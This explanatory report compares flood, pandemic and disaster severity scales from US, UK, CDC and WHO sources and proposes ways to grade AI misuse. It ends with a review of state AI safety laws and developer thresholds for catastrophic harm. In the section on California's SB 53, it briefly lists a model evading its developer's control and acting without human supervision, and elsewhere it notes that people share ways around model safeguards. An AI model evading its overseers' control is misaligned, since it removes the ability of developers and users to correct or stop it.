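Analysts compared events that happen at different rates by multiplying the harm from one event by the number of such events expected in a year. They called the result annualised loss, and AI modellers calculate expected harm the same way. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015* (2015), a later revision, puts the number of floods above the $100 million threshold at about four a year. Each causes an average direct loss of $740 million, so the annualised loss is about $3 billion.

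The extremes cannot be combined in this way. The high estimates for floods are ten a year and $16 billion each, which multiply to $160 billion a year. But that would require every flood in an unusually wet year to be as bad as the worst on record. The department's analysts warned that high frequencies rarely, if ever, occur with high consequences. A modeller of AI misuse can make the same mistake by combining the most pessimistic figures for the number of attackers, their chance of success and the harm they would do.

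For attacks, the analysts measured frequency as successful attacks per year, relying mainly on expert judgement. The experts considered attackers' intentions and abilities but didn't put separate numbers on them. If AI made attacks more likely to succeed, an assessment like this would show a higher frequency but not the reason for it. The AI risk models that separate attempts from the chance of success are better at showing the reason.

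The department aimed for accuracy within a factor of ten, which it thought good enough for broad decisions about preparedness. An estimate of 100 deaths could therefore mean 10 or 1,000, which spans bands 2 to 4 on the UK scale. The low and high estimates show this uncertainty, which a single UK grade would hide. However, a narrow range isn't always a sign of confidence. The range for a reactor accident is $7.5 billion to $16 billion, compared with $107 million to $105 billion for an earthquake. The reactor range may be narrower more because evidence is scarce, since its figures come from one accident, at Three Mile Island, and from power companies' licence applications.

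The choice of percentile can matter even more. The analysts combined 173 past floods, earthquakes, hurricanes and wildfires with a few modelled scenarios, including a pandemic. About 40% of these disasters killed nobody, one in 20 killed 26 people or more, and one in 100 killed about 1,000 or more. The department commonly treated the 95th percentile as a reasonable worst case, which here means 26 deaths and a UK score of 2. The 99th percentile of the same data would give about 1,000 deaths and a score of at least 4, so a threat model that includes a "reasonable worst case" should also give the percentile.

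### Pandemics, hurricanes and the missing attacks

At the best estimate, pandemic influenza carried more risk of death, and more risk of injury and illness, than all the other measured natural hazards and accidents combined. In the department's scenario, a quarter of the population falls ill with a virus about as deadly as the Hong Kong influenza of 1968. Analysts expected such a pandemic every 10 to 60 years and thought it would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans.

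That death toll seems inconsistent with the rest of the scenario. A quarter of the US population in 2011 was about 77 million people. *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* gives the fatality rate in 1968 as less than 0.05% of those who fell ill, so 77 million cases would mean fewer than 40,000 deaths. An earlier draft had 0.5%, which would mean nearly 400,000, and officials corrected the rate in 2015. Influenza would probably still rank first with the lower toll, because the analysts put the fatality risk from earthquakes and from hurricanes at no more than a hundredth of influenza's.

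The ranking by direct economic risk was different. Hurricanes came first because they are so much more frequent than pandemics, although one pandemic would cost about $170 billion, or 30 times as much as an average hurricane. A government that cared most about deaths and one that cared most about property could both use these results, which would be harder if the department had published only a combined score.

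The department still tried to identify the worst events overall by looking for those that were high on most of the six measures, and it named pandemic influenza and hurricanes. This still combines the harms, though roughly, and it gives each measure equal weight, including the distress measure, which repeats three of the others.

None of these rankings includes attacks. The department withheld as classified the frequency of every kind of attack and the death tolls for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so the public cannot tell whether influenza carried more risk than biological terrorism. It also left out cyber events because it had too little data on their consequences. People who model AI misuse would find these missing figures the most useful, but what they can borrow from the assessment is mainly its method.

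### Lost services

The assessment had no measure for the loss of essential services. The Department of Homeland Security mentioned these services only in passing, as something resilient infrastructure keeps running. If a cyberattack shut a region's hospitals for a week, the assessment could have counted extra deaths and lost hospital income, but not hundreds of thousands of cancelled appointments, which would count towards a separate score under the UK method.

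The 2015 revision added physical attacks on the power grid, which counted if they left one or more metropolitan areas without power for at least three hours. Losing a service could now make an event count, but the six measures of harm stayed the same. To estimate deaths from power cuts, analysts started from the 90 extra deaths in New York during the 2003 blackout and assumed about 1.8 deaths for every million person-days without electricity.

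On that assumption, cutting off five million people for two days would kill 18. That is a 2 on the UK scale for deaths, but the UK examples for electricity put a cut of over 18 hours to at least a million people at level 4. Measuring the attack only by its death toll would miss most of what makes it serious. An assessment can also omit deaths. A draft chapter on accidental and natural grid failures, in *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), gives an average of 61.2 reported failures a year but does not consider any deaths they may have caused.

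### What replaced the 2011 assessment

The 2015 revision kept the six measures and still did not combine them. It added droughts and winter storms, but with a threshold of $1 billion, because several of each cause losses in the hundreds of millions every year. Analysts treated grid failures and urban fires separately because other disasters can cause them, so including them in the comparison would have counted the same harm twice.

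The revision also narrowed some definitions. An armed assault now counted only if it hurt someone other than the attacker and the US government considered it terrorism. Two shootings with the same number of victims could therefore be treated differently because of the gunman's motive. This may suit a department with a counterterrorism mission, but a developer deciding whether to release an AI model has to consider anyone who might misuse it.

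FEMA took another approach in 2019. WaterISAC's *Overview and Methodology for Completing 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification* (2019), a notice for water utilities, explains that a 2018 law required the agency to assess gaps in the country's preparedness. FEMA used 29 standard impacts, stated as quantities that responders would have to deal with. Its templates for communities include the number of customers without water, wastewater, communications or power, and how quickly each service could be restored. These figures fill the gap in the 2011 measures, and counting customers leaves assessors less room to disagree than choosing between "moderate" and "high".

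Russell Lundberg's 2013 dissertation at RAND, a policy institute, used structured group discussion to rank threats. Near-final drafts of its risk summaries had already helped the department plan the 2011 assessment. RAND published another method for characterising homeland security risks in 2018. No single approach has become standard, and RAND has since pointed out that FEMA requires communities in certain grant programmes to complete two separate risk assessments.

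FEMA's National Risk Index is the kind of combined score that the 2011 analysts avoided. According to *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the index covers 18 natural hazards, expresses harm to people, buildings and farms in dollars, and then adjusts for each community's vulnerability and resilience. The auditors found that FEMA had not consistently tested how much its choices of data and method changed the scores, and recommended that it do so whenever it makes significant changes. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, disagreed with the recommendation, saying that no further data updates are planned.

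In March 2025 the White House ordered a register with a narrower subject than the 2011 assessment, but the register was still not in place in June 2026. It is meant to quantify "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users", which would make lost services its main focus. The order requires a review at least every four years but does not specify what units to use or whether to combine them. The White House also told officials to reconsider the 2011 directive behind the earlier assessment and to move away from planning for all hazards.

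## How do pandemic frameworks grade severity?

The UK and US governments grade emergencies before they happen. Health agencies also have to grade a pandemic while it is under way, before anyone knows how many people will fall ill or how many of those will die. People who grade AI misuse often have as little evidence, so the health agencies' methods for grading under this uncertainty may be worth borrowing.

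### The 2007 index and the 2009 pandemic

In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which sorted pandemics into five categories by their case-fatality ratio, the share of people with the disease who die of it. According to *A model-based economic analysis of pre-pandemic influenza vaccination cost-effectiveness*, category 1 covered ratios below 0.1% and category 5 covered ratios of 2% or more. A pandemic that killed 0.25% of patients fell in category 2, and one that killed 1.5% in category 4.

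A new H1N1 influenza virus appeared two years later, and CDC's 2017 guidance, *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza*, describes the response. By 1 May 2009 the agency had reports of 141 confirmed US cases and one death, and of deaths among healthy young adults in Mexico. It advised communities with confirmed cases to consider closing their schools. By 5 May it had reports of 403 cases, with low rates of hospitalisation and death, and it told schools they did not need to close. Some health departments then struggled to explain the change to communities that had already closed schools or were about to.

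The index was of little use in those weeks because its one input, the case-fatality ratio, was the number officials knew least about. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) puts the early ratio at 0.3%, about ten times the estimate after researchers allowed for undetected cases. That correction moved the ratio from well above the limit for category 1 to well below it. Early counts miss most people with mild illness, which makes a disease look deadlier than it is. Deaths can also come weeks after the first symptoms, which makes it look less deadly, but Reed and colleagues thought this mattered less for influenza.

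Even an accurate ratio would have left out how many people catch the disease. At a ratio of 0.2%, a pandemic that made 10% of Americans ill in 2010 would have killed about 62,000 people, and one that made 30% ill would have killed about 185,000, yet both belong in category 2. The ratio also doesn't measure how many workers would be absent or how many patients would need a hospital bed.

### Separate scales for spread and severity

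Reed and colleagues, who worked at CDC, proposed grading the two things separately, and the agency adopted their method as the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework. Transmissibility, or how easily the virus spreads, gets a score from 1 to 5. Clinical severity, or how ill it makes the people who catch it, gets a score from 1 to 7. To set the cut-offs, the researchers looked up the values that each measure had taken in influenza seasons and pandemics since 1918 and divided the range into steps. These are the cut-offs for five of the nine measures:

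| Score | Share of community ill | R0 | Case-fatality ratio | Share of the ill in hospital | Deaths as a share of hospitalisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | <10% | <1.1 | <0.02% | <0.5% | <3% |
| 2 | 11–15% | 1.2–1.3 | 0.02–0.05% | 0.5–0.8% | 4–6% |
| 3 | 16–20% | 1.4–1.5 | 0.05–0.1% | 0.8–1.5% | 7–9% |
| 4 | 21–24% | 1.6–1.7 | 0.1–0.25% | 1.5–3% | 10–12% |
| 5 | >25% | >1.8 | 0.25–0.5% | 3–5% | 13–15% |
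| 6 | – | – | 0.5–1% | 5–7% | 16–18% |
| 7 | – | – | >1% | >7% | >18% |

R0 is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. The other four measures of transmissibility are the shares of people who fall ill in schools, in workplaces and in households with a patient, and the peak share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness. When several measures are available for an axis, the median of their scores gives the position on it.

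The two axes have very different ranges. The limits for the case-fatality ratio roughly double from one score to the next, rising fiftyfold from 0.02% to 1%. The limits for the share of the community who fall ill rise in nearly equal steps, and the highest is only two and a half times the lowest.

Reed and colleagues didn't use total deaths as a standard measure of severity. The technical appendix to *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* explains that a high death toll could mean that the virus is unusually deadly or that many people caught it. A count of deaths from AI-assisted attacks is ambiguous in the same way, because a rising total could mean worse attacks or more of them.

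### A rough grade first

While data are scarce, officials choose only between "low-moderate" and "moderate-high" on each axis. The dividing lines include an R0 of about 1.8, illness in 20% of a patient's household, a case-fatality ratio of 1% and a hospitalisation ratio of 10%. Officials also consider laboratory evidence, such as genetic markers and how the virus behaves in animals, although results in ferrets may not hold for humans.

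Early case-fatality ratios in 2009 were about ten times too high, so Reed and colleagues set the midpoint for the ratio ten times higher in the initial, rough assessment than in the later, finer one. On the rough scale, the crude ratio of 0.3% from spring 2009 counts as low-moderate, which turned out to be right.

The two choices give four quadrants, which call for different measures. If severity is high, officials might offer early treatment to everyone who is ill and try to slow the spread. If the illness is mild but spreads widely, they might prepare for absent students and staff. A rough grade with only two levels on each axis can therefore still change a decision.

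### Four pandemics on the grid

Reed and colleagues then plotted past pandemics on the finer scales:

| Pandemic | Transmissibility (1–5) | Severity (1–7) | Case-fatality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 5 | 7 | 2.04% |
| 1957 | 4 | 4 | 0.1–0.3% |
| 1968 | 4 | 3 | 0.05% |
| 2009 | 3 | 2 | 0.007–0.048% |

The old index would put the 1968 and 2009 pandemics in category 1, but they differ on both axes here. The two axes also account for the death toll fairly well. In 2009 about 20% of Americans fell ill and about 0.02% of those died, which comes to about 12,000 deaths in a population of 309 million, close to CDC's later estimate. If a quarter of the same population fell ill and the fatality ratio matched 1918's, nearly 1.6 million people would die.

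A single point can hide large differences between groups. In 2009, 26% of Americans under 18 fell ill, which is a 5 for transmissibility, but only 0.005% of those died, which is a 1 for severity. People over 65 scored 2 for transmissibility and 4 for severity. Despite the low severity score for children, more than twice as many died as in an ordinary influenza season, because so many of them caught the virus.

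The framework has some of the same flaws as the UK scales. The ratio for 1968, 0.05%, is on the boundary between bands 2 and 3, and the researchers chose 3. They also gave the 2009 pandemic a 2 for a hospitalisation ratio printed as 0.05%, which belongs in band 1. The appendix gives a range of 0.16% to 1.44%, so the printed figure is probably a mistake. The verbal labels are also inconsistent. CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)*, a web page for the public, calls the 2009 pandemic's severity "moderate", but the chart in CDC's *HHS Pandemic Planning Scenarios* puts moderate at 4, and the 2009 pandemic scored 2.

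### Thresholds from each country's own past

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) in 2017. WHO does not set one table of cut-offs for every country. WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA* traces the method to 2011, when the World Health Assembly asked for a way to assess the severity of every influenza epidemic, whether seasonal or pandemic. The current edition, WHO's *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)* (2024), has four indicators: transmissibility, seriousness of disease, morbidity and mortality, and impact on health care capacity. The earlier edition had three, and its "impact" indicator covered both deaths and pressure on hospitals. *PISA*, a notice from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), explains that the revision drew on lessons from Covid-19, including the need to monitor health systems.

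Each country chooses measures that it already collects and sets thresholds from its own past seasons. It can then compare each new week with those thresholds and grade it on a scale from below baseline to extraordinary. *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia* (2018) set thresholds from the 2012 to 2016 seasons and found that the 2017 season had high transmissibility and extraordinary impact. Canada adopted the method in its national influenza programme and, according to *Establishing Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) parameters and thresholds for Canada's FluWatch*, also tried it on RSV, another respiratory virus.

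These grades show whether something is unusual for a given country. They are much less useful for comparing countries, partly because the statistical methods differ. Pung and Lee (2019), in *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework*, set most of Singapore's alert thresholds at the 70th and 90th percentiles of the previous two years. If the next year is like those two, about one week in ten will still pass the upper threshold. A run of bad years would raise the thresholds, so the same number of patients would get a lower grade.

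A company that tracked AI-assisted fraud could use relative thresholds like these, since fraud happens every week and a sudden rise would stand out. Such thresholds would not work for biological attacks, because the baseline is close to zero and a single case would count as extraordinary however little harm it did.

### Grading Covid-19

Covid-19 let researchers try both frameworks on a virus other than influenza. *Assessing the severity of COVID-19* (Freitas, Napimoga and Donalisio, 2020) placed the disease on the CDC grid in the first months of the pandemic, using mainly Chinese data. An R0 of 2.0 to 2.5 and a household attack rate of 22% each scored 5 for transmissibility. Most of the severity scores were 6 or 7, which put Covid-19 close to the 1918 pandemic.

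The estimates behind those scores varied widely. Among confirmed cases in China, the share who died fell from 15.6% in early January to 0.8% from February onwards, partly because some of the later patients were still in hospital. This twentyfold drop moved the score only from 7 to 6. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* (Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues, 2020) found peer-reviewed estimates of R0 from 2.1 to 5.1 for Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, but all of them score 5.

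The severity grade also stayed fairly stable when researchers tried to count mild infections. Biggerstaff and colleagues report two studies from mainland China that estimated deaths at around 0.6% of all infections. If about a third of infected people have no symptoms, as CDC assumed in May 2020, that is roughly 0.9% of those who fall ill, which scores 6. The ratio was much higher in Wuhan, where *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19* estimates that 4.54% of people with symptoms died, which scores 7.

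But the risk of death varied too much by age for a single score to describe everyone. *Missing science* (Bhatia, Sledge and Baral, 2022) lists CDC's planning estimates from May 2020, which put the case-fatality ratio at 0.05% for people under 50 (a 2 or 3 on the agency's own scale), 0.2% for those aged 50 to 64 (a 4) and 1.3% for those over 65 (a 7).

Bhatia and colleagues searched CDC's public website and found no sign that the agency had applied its framework to Covid-19. The agency had published planning scenarios instead. They also reviewed 103 analytic studies by US public health officials and found that only one estimated the case-fatality ratio, which the framework needs. Freitas and colleagues had shown that outsiders could fill in the framework's grid within weeks, so it was workable, but it seems to have lacked a rule requiring anyone to use it.

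*Establishing a COVID‐19 pandemic severity assessment surveillance system in Ireland* (Domegan, Garvey and colleagues, 2021) adapted the WHO method to the first wave, from March to June 2020. Covid-19 had no past seasons, so the paper used influenza thresholds for many measures. It also added a level called "super-extraordinary" to compare the peaks of different waves. Deaths among people aged 65 and over stayed above the extraordinary threshold for seven weeks and peaked at 497 per million in a single week. For children under 15, most measures of impact stayed below baseline.

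The grades could conflict even within one age group and one indicator. Among people aged 15 to 64, 0.5% of confirmed cases died, which counted as low, while 19% of hospital patients needed intensive care, which counted as extraordinary. An average would have suggested a moderately serious disease, although neither grade was moderate. Domegan and colleagues displayed the grades side by side in coloured charts.

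### Adapting the UK register to health

In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published an assessment of 22 health risks that adapts the national register's method to a narrower field. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) keeps the reasonable worst-case scenario, the five-year period and the 1 to 5 scores for likelihood and impact. The agency replaced the register's seven dimensions with three: direct harm to health, effects on health and social care, and wider social and economic effects. It also changed the bands for deaths:

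| Score | Deaths, UK register | Deaths, UKHSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 0–40 |
| 2 | 9–40 | 41–200 |
| 3 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 1,001–5,000 |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |

UKHSA scores any toll between 9 and 5,000 deaths one point lower than in the register. The agency attributes the differences to its focus on health. The change makes some sense for an assessment made up mostly of diseases, because it separates an outbreak that kills 2,000 people from one that kills 20,000. But UKHSA kept the register's bands for economic cost, so 500 deaths get the same score as a cost in the hundreds of millions, rather than in the billions as in the register.

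When a risk appears in both documents, UKHSA uses the register's scenario, including the one for an influenza pandemic, but the final scores still differ slightly. Anyone who adapts a scale for AI safety should expect similar differences and should give the adapted scale a different name, so that readers don't assume a 3 means the same thing on both scales.

The agency's single impact score doesn't separate how deadly a disease is from how easily it spreads. In one of its scenarios, an avian influenza virus infects 2,000 people in the UK and kills 500 before officials bring it under control, and the deaths get a 3. On the CDC grid, this outbreak would score 7 for severity, since a quarter of the patients die, and 1 for transmissibility. A mild pandemic with the same 500 deaths would score low for severity and high for transmissibility, and planners would need to prepare for it very differently.

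UKHSA shows its confidence with arrows on the chart, which extend by one grade when confidence is moderate and by two when it is low. Assessors who have no evidence on whether a risk would fall more heavily on certain groups can answer "information gap" instead of guessing. A threat modeller could easily copy both features.

The agency did not score "Disease X", a hypothetical new pathogen. It expected such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, but did not think its method suited an entirely hypothetical threat. Many AI misuse scenarios are also hypothetical, with no past attacks to supply figures, so the method should be adapted to them cautiously.

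### Two axes for AI misuse

An AI threat model could grade the number of successful attacks in a year on one axis and the harm done by each attack on the other. Anterola and colleagues multiply these two quantities in their formula for expected harm, but separate axes would let an assessor show what kind of uplift AI provides. More attempts or a better chance of success would move a scenario along the first axis, while attacks on larger victims would move it along the second.

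Suppose AI helps criminals defraud 100,000 people of £2,000 each, and helps another group carry out one attack on a hospital network that costs £200 million. Both cost the same in total, so both score 3 for cost on the UK scale, but an AI company would want to treat them differently. It could fight the fraud by looking for accounts that produce many similar messages, and this would still do some good if it missed a few. If it missed the hospital attack, the whole loss would occur, so it would have more reason to restrict the relevant capability to verified users.

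Two axes would also help grade a case in which a hundred strangers each use the same model to kill five people. Assessors could record a hundred attacks, each scoring 1 for deaths, without deciding whether they are all one event. They would still have to look at both scores, since many small attacks can add up to a large toll, as children's deaths did in the 2009 pandemic.

The steps on the first axis would have to be much larger than CDC's, because the number of successful attacks could range from one to hundreds of thousands, while the share of people who fall ill in an influenza epidemic varies only severalfold. Tenfold bands, like those the UK uses for cost, would be more suitable.

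### Provisional grades

AI developers could also give a rough grade first and refine it later. Before release they have only test results, which are a little like experiments on ferrets. After release they may also have reports of real misuse. A developer could start with two levels on each axis and state in advance when it will review the grade and what evidence would change it.

CDC could correct its early cut-offs because it knew the direction and rough size of the errors in the 2009 figures. AI developers can't make a similar correction. Novices in a study may do better than real criminals because they have equipment and free time, or worse because a determined criminal would keep trying for longer. Reports of misuse cover only the attempts a company detects, and it may never learn how many it missed.

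It also matters whether the developer can reverse its decision. In 2009 the CDC changed its advice on schools within four days, though this caused some confusion. A company that runs a model on its own servers can likewise add restrictions when a grade rises. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so the first grade has to be cautious for that decision.

### Why misuse does not spread like a virus

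CDC's first axis relies on a regular pattern of spread that AI misuse lacks. Researchers can estimate R0 from the early growth in cases, with reasonable precision after only a few hundred cases, according to the appendix to *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*. This works because each case comes from an earlier one through contact between people, whether or not anyone intends it. AI-assisted frauds do not cause further frauds in this way. Three hundred of them might all be the work of one gang and stop when the police arrest its members, or someone might publish a tool that makes the same fraud easy for thousands of others.

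AI misuse can be somewhat contagious, since criminals copy each other and people share ways around a model's safeguards. People also change the course of epidemics. Biggerstaff and colleagues report that in China, peer-reviewed estimates of how many people each patient infected on average fell from 2.3–2.6 to between 0.4 and 1.0 after the travel restrictions of January 2020. Averages can mislead for diseases too. In Shenzhen, about 9% of cases caused 80% of infections.

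Unlike a virus, an attacker can plan around countermeasures. If a company blocks one route, a determined attacker can switch to another model or method, or choose an easier target. The two axes can also affect each other. A model that makes very destructive attacks possible may attract people who would not have bothered with small ones, so an assessor cannot assume the number of attacks will stay the same as the harm per attack rises.

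For these reasons, it is safer to use a misuse grid to describe a scenario than to make a forecast. Assessors should base the score for spread on stated assumptions about who has access to the model, how many of them want to cause harm and how many have the skill to succeed. Those assumptions can be wrong, but other assessors can see and challenge them, which they could not do with a growth rate taken from a handful of incidents.

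The CDC framework would apply most directly to an attack with a contagious pathogen, because the harm would be an epidemic. Assessors could grade the outbreak on the existing scales, using its R0 and case-fatality ratio as they would for a natural disease. Before an attack, they would have to guess both numbers and separately estimate how many people would be willing to release such a pathogen.

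## How is severe AI harm defined today?

Three US states have laws that set a threshold for severe harm by AI developers' systems, and OpenAI uses a much higher threshold for its own decisions. The states classify harm as catastrophic starting at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, a level that would be moderate at most on the UK register's scale. Most of these definitions set a single threshold, but some researchers have proposed scales with several grades, more like the ones governments use for floods and pandemics.

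### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

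The model also has to contribute to the incident in one of three ways. It might give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both repeat this definition almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's legal analysis, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, finds the same definition in New York and California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to both. A developer can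 therefore use one severity threshold in all three states.

California's legislators changed the threshold while working on the bill. An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, with the same $1 billion alternative, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The legislators halved the number of people but also narrowed what counts as one event. The draft covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and the final version covers only a single incident.

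If a gang used a model to make a chemical weapon and then killed four people in each of 30 attacks, the scheme would probably have met the draft definition because it caused 120 deaths in total. Under the final law, each attack would likely be a separate incident with four deaths, so none would qualify. UK officials looked for a single source and a single area, so they might have treated the attacks as one event if they all happened in the same city.

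The change from 100 people to 50 would not have affected the rating on the UK scale, because 51 deaths and 101 deaths both fall in band 3, which runs from 41 to 200.

### What counts towards the threshold

Deaths and serious injuries count equally and can be added together. A chemical attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 41 would pass the threshold, although on the UK scale it would score only 2 for deaths and 2 for casualties. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would pass as well.

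None of the three laws defines "serious injury", so assessors could disagree about whether an event meets the threshold. The 1995 nerve agent attack in Tokyo, which killed 13 people and injured thousands, would meet it if at least 38 of the injured were seriously hurt.

The financial threshold is also limited to property damage. The property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. The UK's figure for economic cost includes lost working hours, which are hard to describe as damage to property. If a model acting alone destroyed $1.1 billion of port machinery, the loss would clearly qualify, but it's debatable whether the same amount of trade lost because the model closed the port would.

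For people who study misuse, the definition's main limitation is that it requires the model to play a particular role. Suppose a criminal directs a model through every stage of a cyberattack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The attack seems to fall outside the definition because the criminal supervised the model throughout. An attack that killed 60 people with a nerve agent the model helped to make would fall inside it, although both attacks score 3 for deaths on the UK scale.

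The laws also exclude risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion and the requirement that the model "materially contribute" are both rough tests of what AI adds, and neither sets a numerical threshold.

The states also put no number on likelihood. They require a risk that is "foreseeable and material", whereas the UK register sorts the chance of an emergency into bands. Two assessors could agree that an attack had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 500 people, but disagree about whether the risk was material.

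### What the laws require

All three laws require developers to look for catastrophic risks and explain how they manage them, but none bans a model for posing such a risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets its thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. It also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

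States can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. So a company that promised in its framework to withhold any model above a certain level could be fined for releasing one. From 2028 Illinois will also require an annual independent audit, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

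The laws allow a company's framework to have "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer could grade harm on a scale like the UK's within the framework it already has to publish.

The same definition determines which incidents developers have to report. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one occurred. All three states require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

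Some incidents are reportable at a much lower level of harm. One injury is enough if the developer lost control of the model or someone stole its weights. But if an ordinary user misuses a model and kills 40 people, the developer generally has no duty to report it, because the harm is below the threshold for catastrophic risk. State agencies will compile annual summaries of the reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These summaries will give people who model misuse little data on attacks in the UK's lower bands, which are probably the most common.

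California's threshold for "catastrophic risk" may not change soon. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI uses one threshold to comply with the law and another to decide which dangers to track most closely. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses in a single incident.

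OpenAI's wording is close to California's definition, but it mentions only deaths, while the law also covers serious injuries. OpenAI introduces the figures with "including", so it may well assess injuries too. Still, a tester who relied only on this wording could dismiss an attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200, even though it would be well above the legal threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the higher threshold. It requires that a tracked capability be able to cause "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, this is about 40 times the legal threshold for people and 200 times the one for money. The footnote doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

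OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. It acknowledges in the governance framework that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI tracks a capability that could lead to severe harm only if it meets four other criteria, including that the harm would be impossible with existing tools and that it would be immediate or could not be remedied. OpenAI sets two levels for each tracked capability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them even during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

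Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, much like OpenAI's figures. The policy tied stronger safeguards to what a model could do, without requiring an estimate of deaths. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, refers to "severe harm" but doesn't give a number of deaths or a sum of money. It also sets capability levels at which the company considers stronger security and limits on use. Both companies are large enough for the state laws to apply, so they must also work with the 50-person threshold.

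### The thresholds on the UK bands

The table shows where each threshold starts on the UK scales for deaths and economic cost, at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound:

| Threshold | People | Money | Single incident? | UK band, deaths | UK band, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | 3, if all die | 3 |
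| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | Not required | 5, if all die | 5 |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions | Not stated | 5 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | No number | No number | Not stated | – | – |

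At that exchange rate, $1 billion is about £770 million, which is in the UK band for hundreds of millions of pounds. The legal thresholds for deaths and for money therefore start in the same band, although UK officials also count costs beyond property.

These thresholds set only a minimum level of harm. An attack that kills 51 people and one that kills 51,000 are both catastrophic under California law, while the UK scale puts them two bands apart.

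### Why "catastrophic" can mean "moderate"

A death toll of 51 is catastrophic in California and moderate in the UK mainly because California uses its label as a legal trigger, while the UK uses its grades for planning. UK officials have only five grades for emergencies ranging from a plant disease to a pandemic, and they call 51 deaths "moderate" because some of those emergencies would kill thousands. The grade helps them decide where to put resources, and no legal duties depend on it.

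Legislators only need to separate the risks that developers must assess and report from those they can leave out. Where they draw the line should depend on how burdensome the duties are and how bad it would be to miss a risk. Writing an assessment is a small burden compared with 50 deaths, so it makes sense to require one at a fairly low level of harm. Halting a model's development is a much larger burden, which is a reason for a company to reserve that step for much larger dangers.

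The difference causes trouble when people use the words without the numbers. All three states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that takes "catastrophic" to mean thousands of deaths might announce that its model poses no catastrophic risk, even though its own tests suggested that the model could help someone kill 100 people. The laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, but the company could avoid the problem by stating how many deaths it means.

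### Capability levels as a substitute

Because deaths are hard to estimate, developers have mostly graded what a model can do. OpenAI has three tiers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At tier 1, a model offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. At tier 2, it can help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. At tier 3, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the technical work without a person.

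Testers can check these descriptions more directly than a predicted death toll. They can give novices a set of laboratory problems and see whether the model helps. The tiers also change decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It released Astra on 3 September and wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached that level and that the company had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions as a result.

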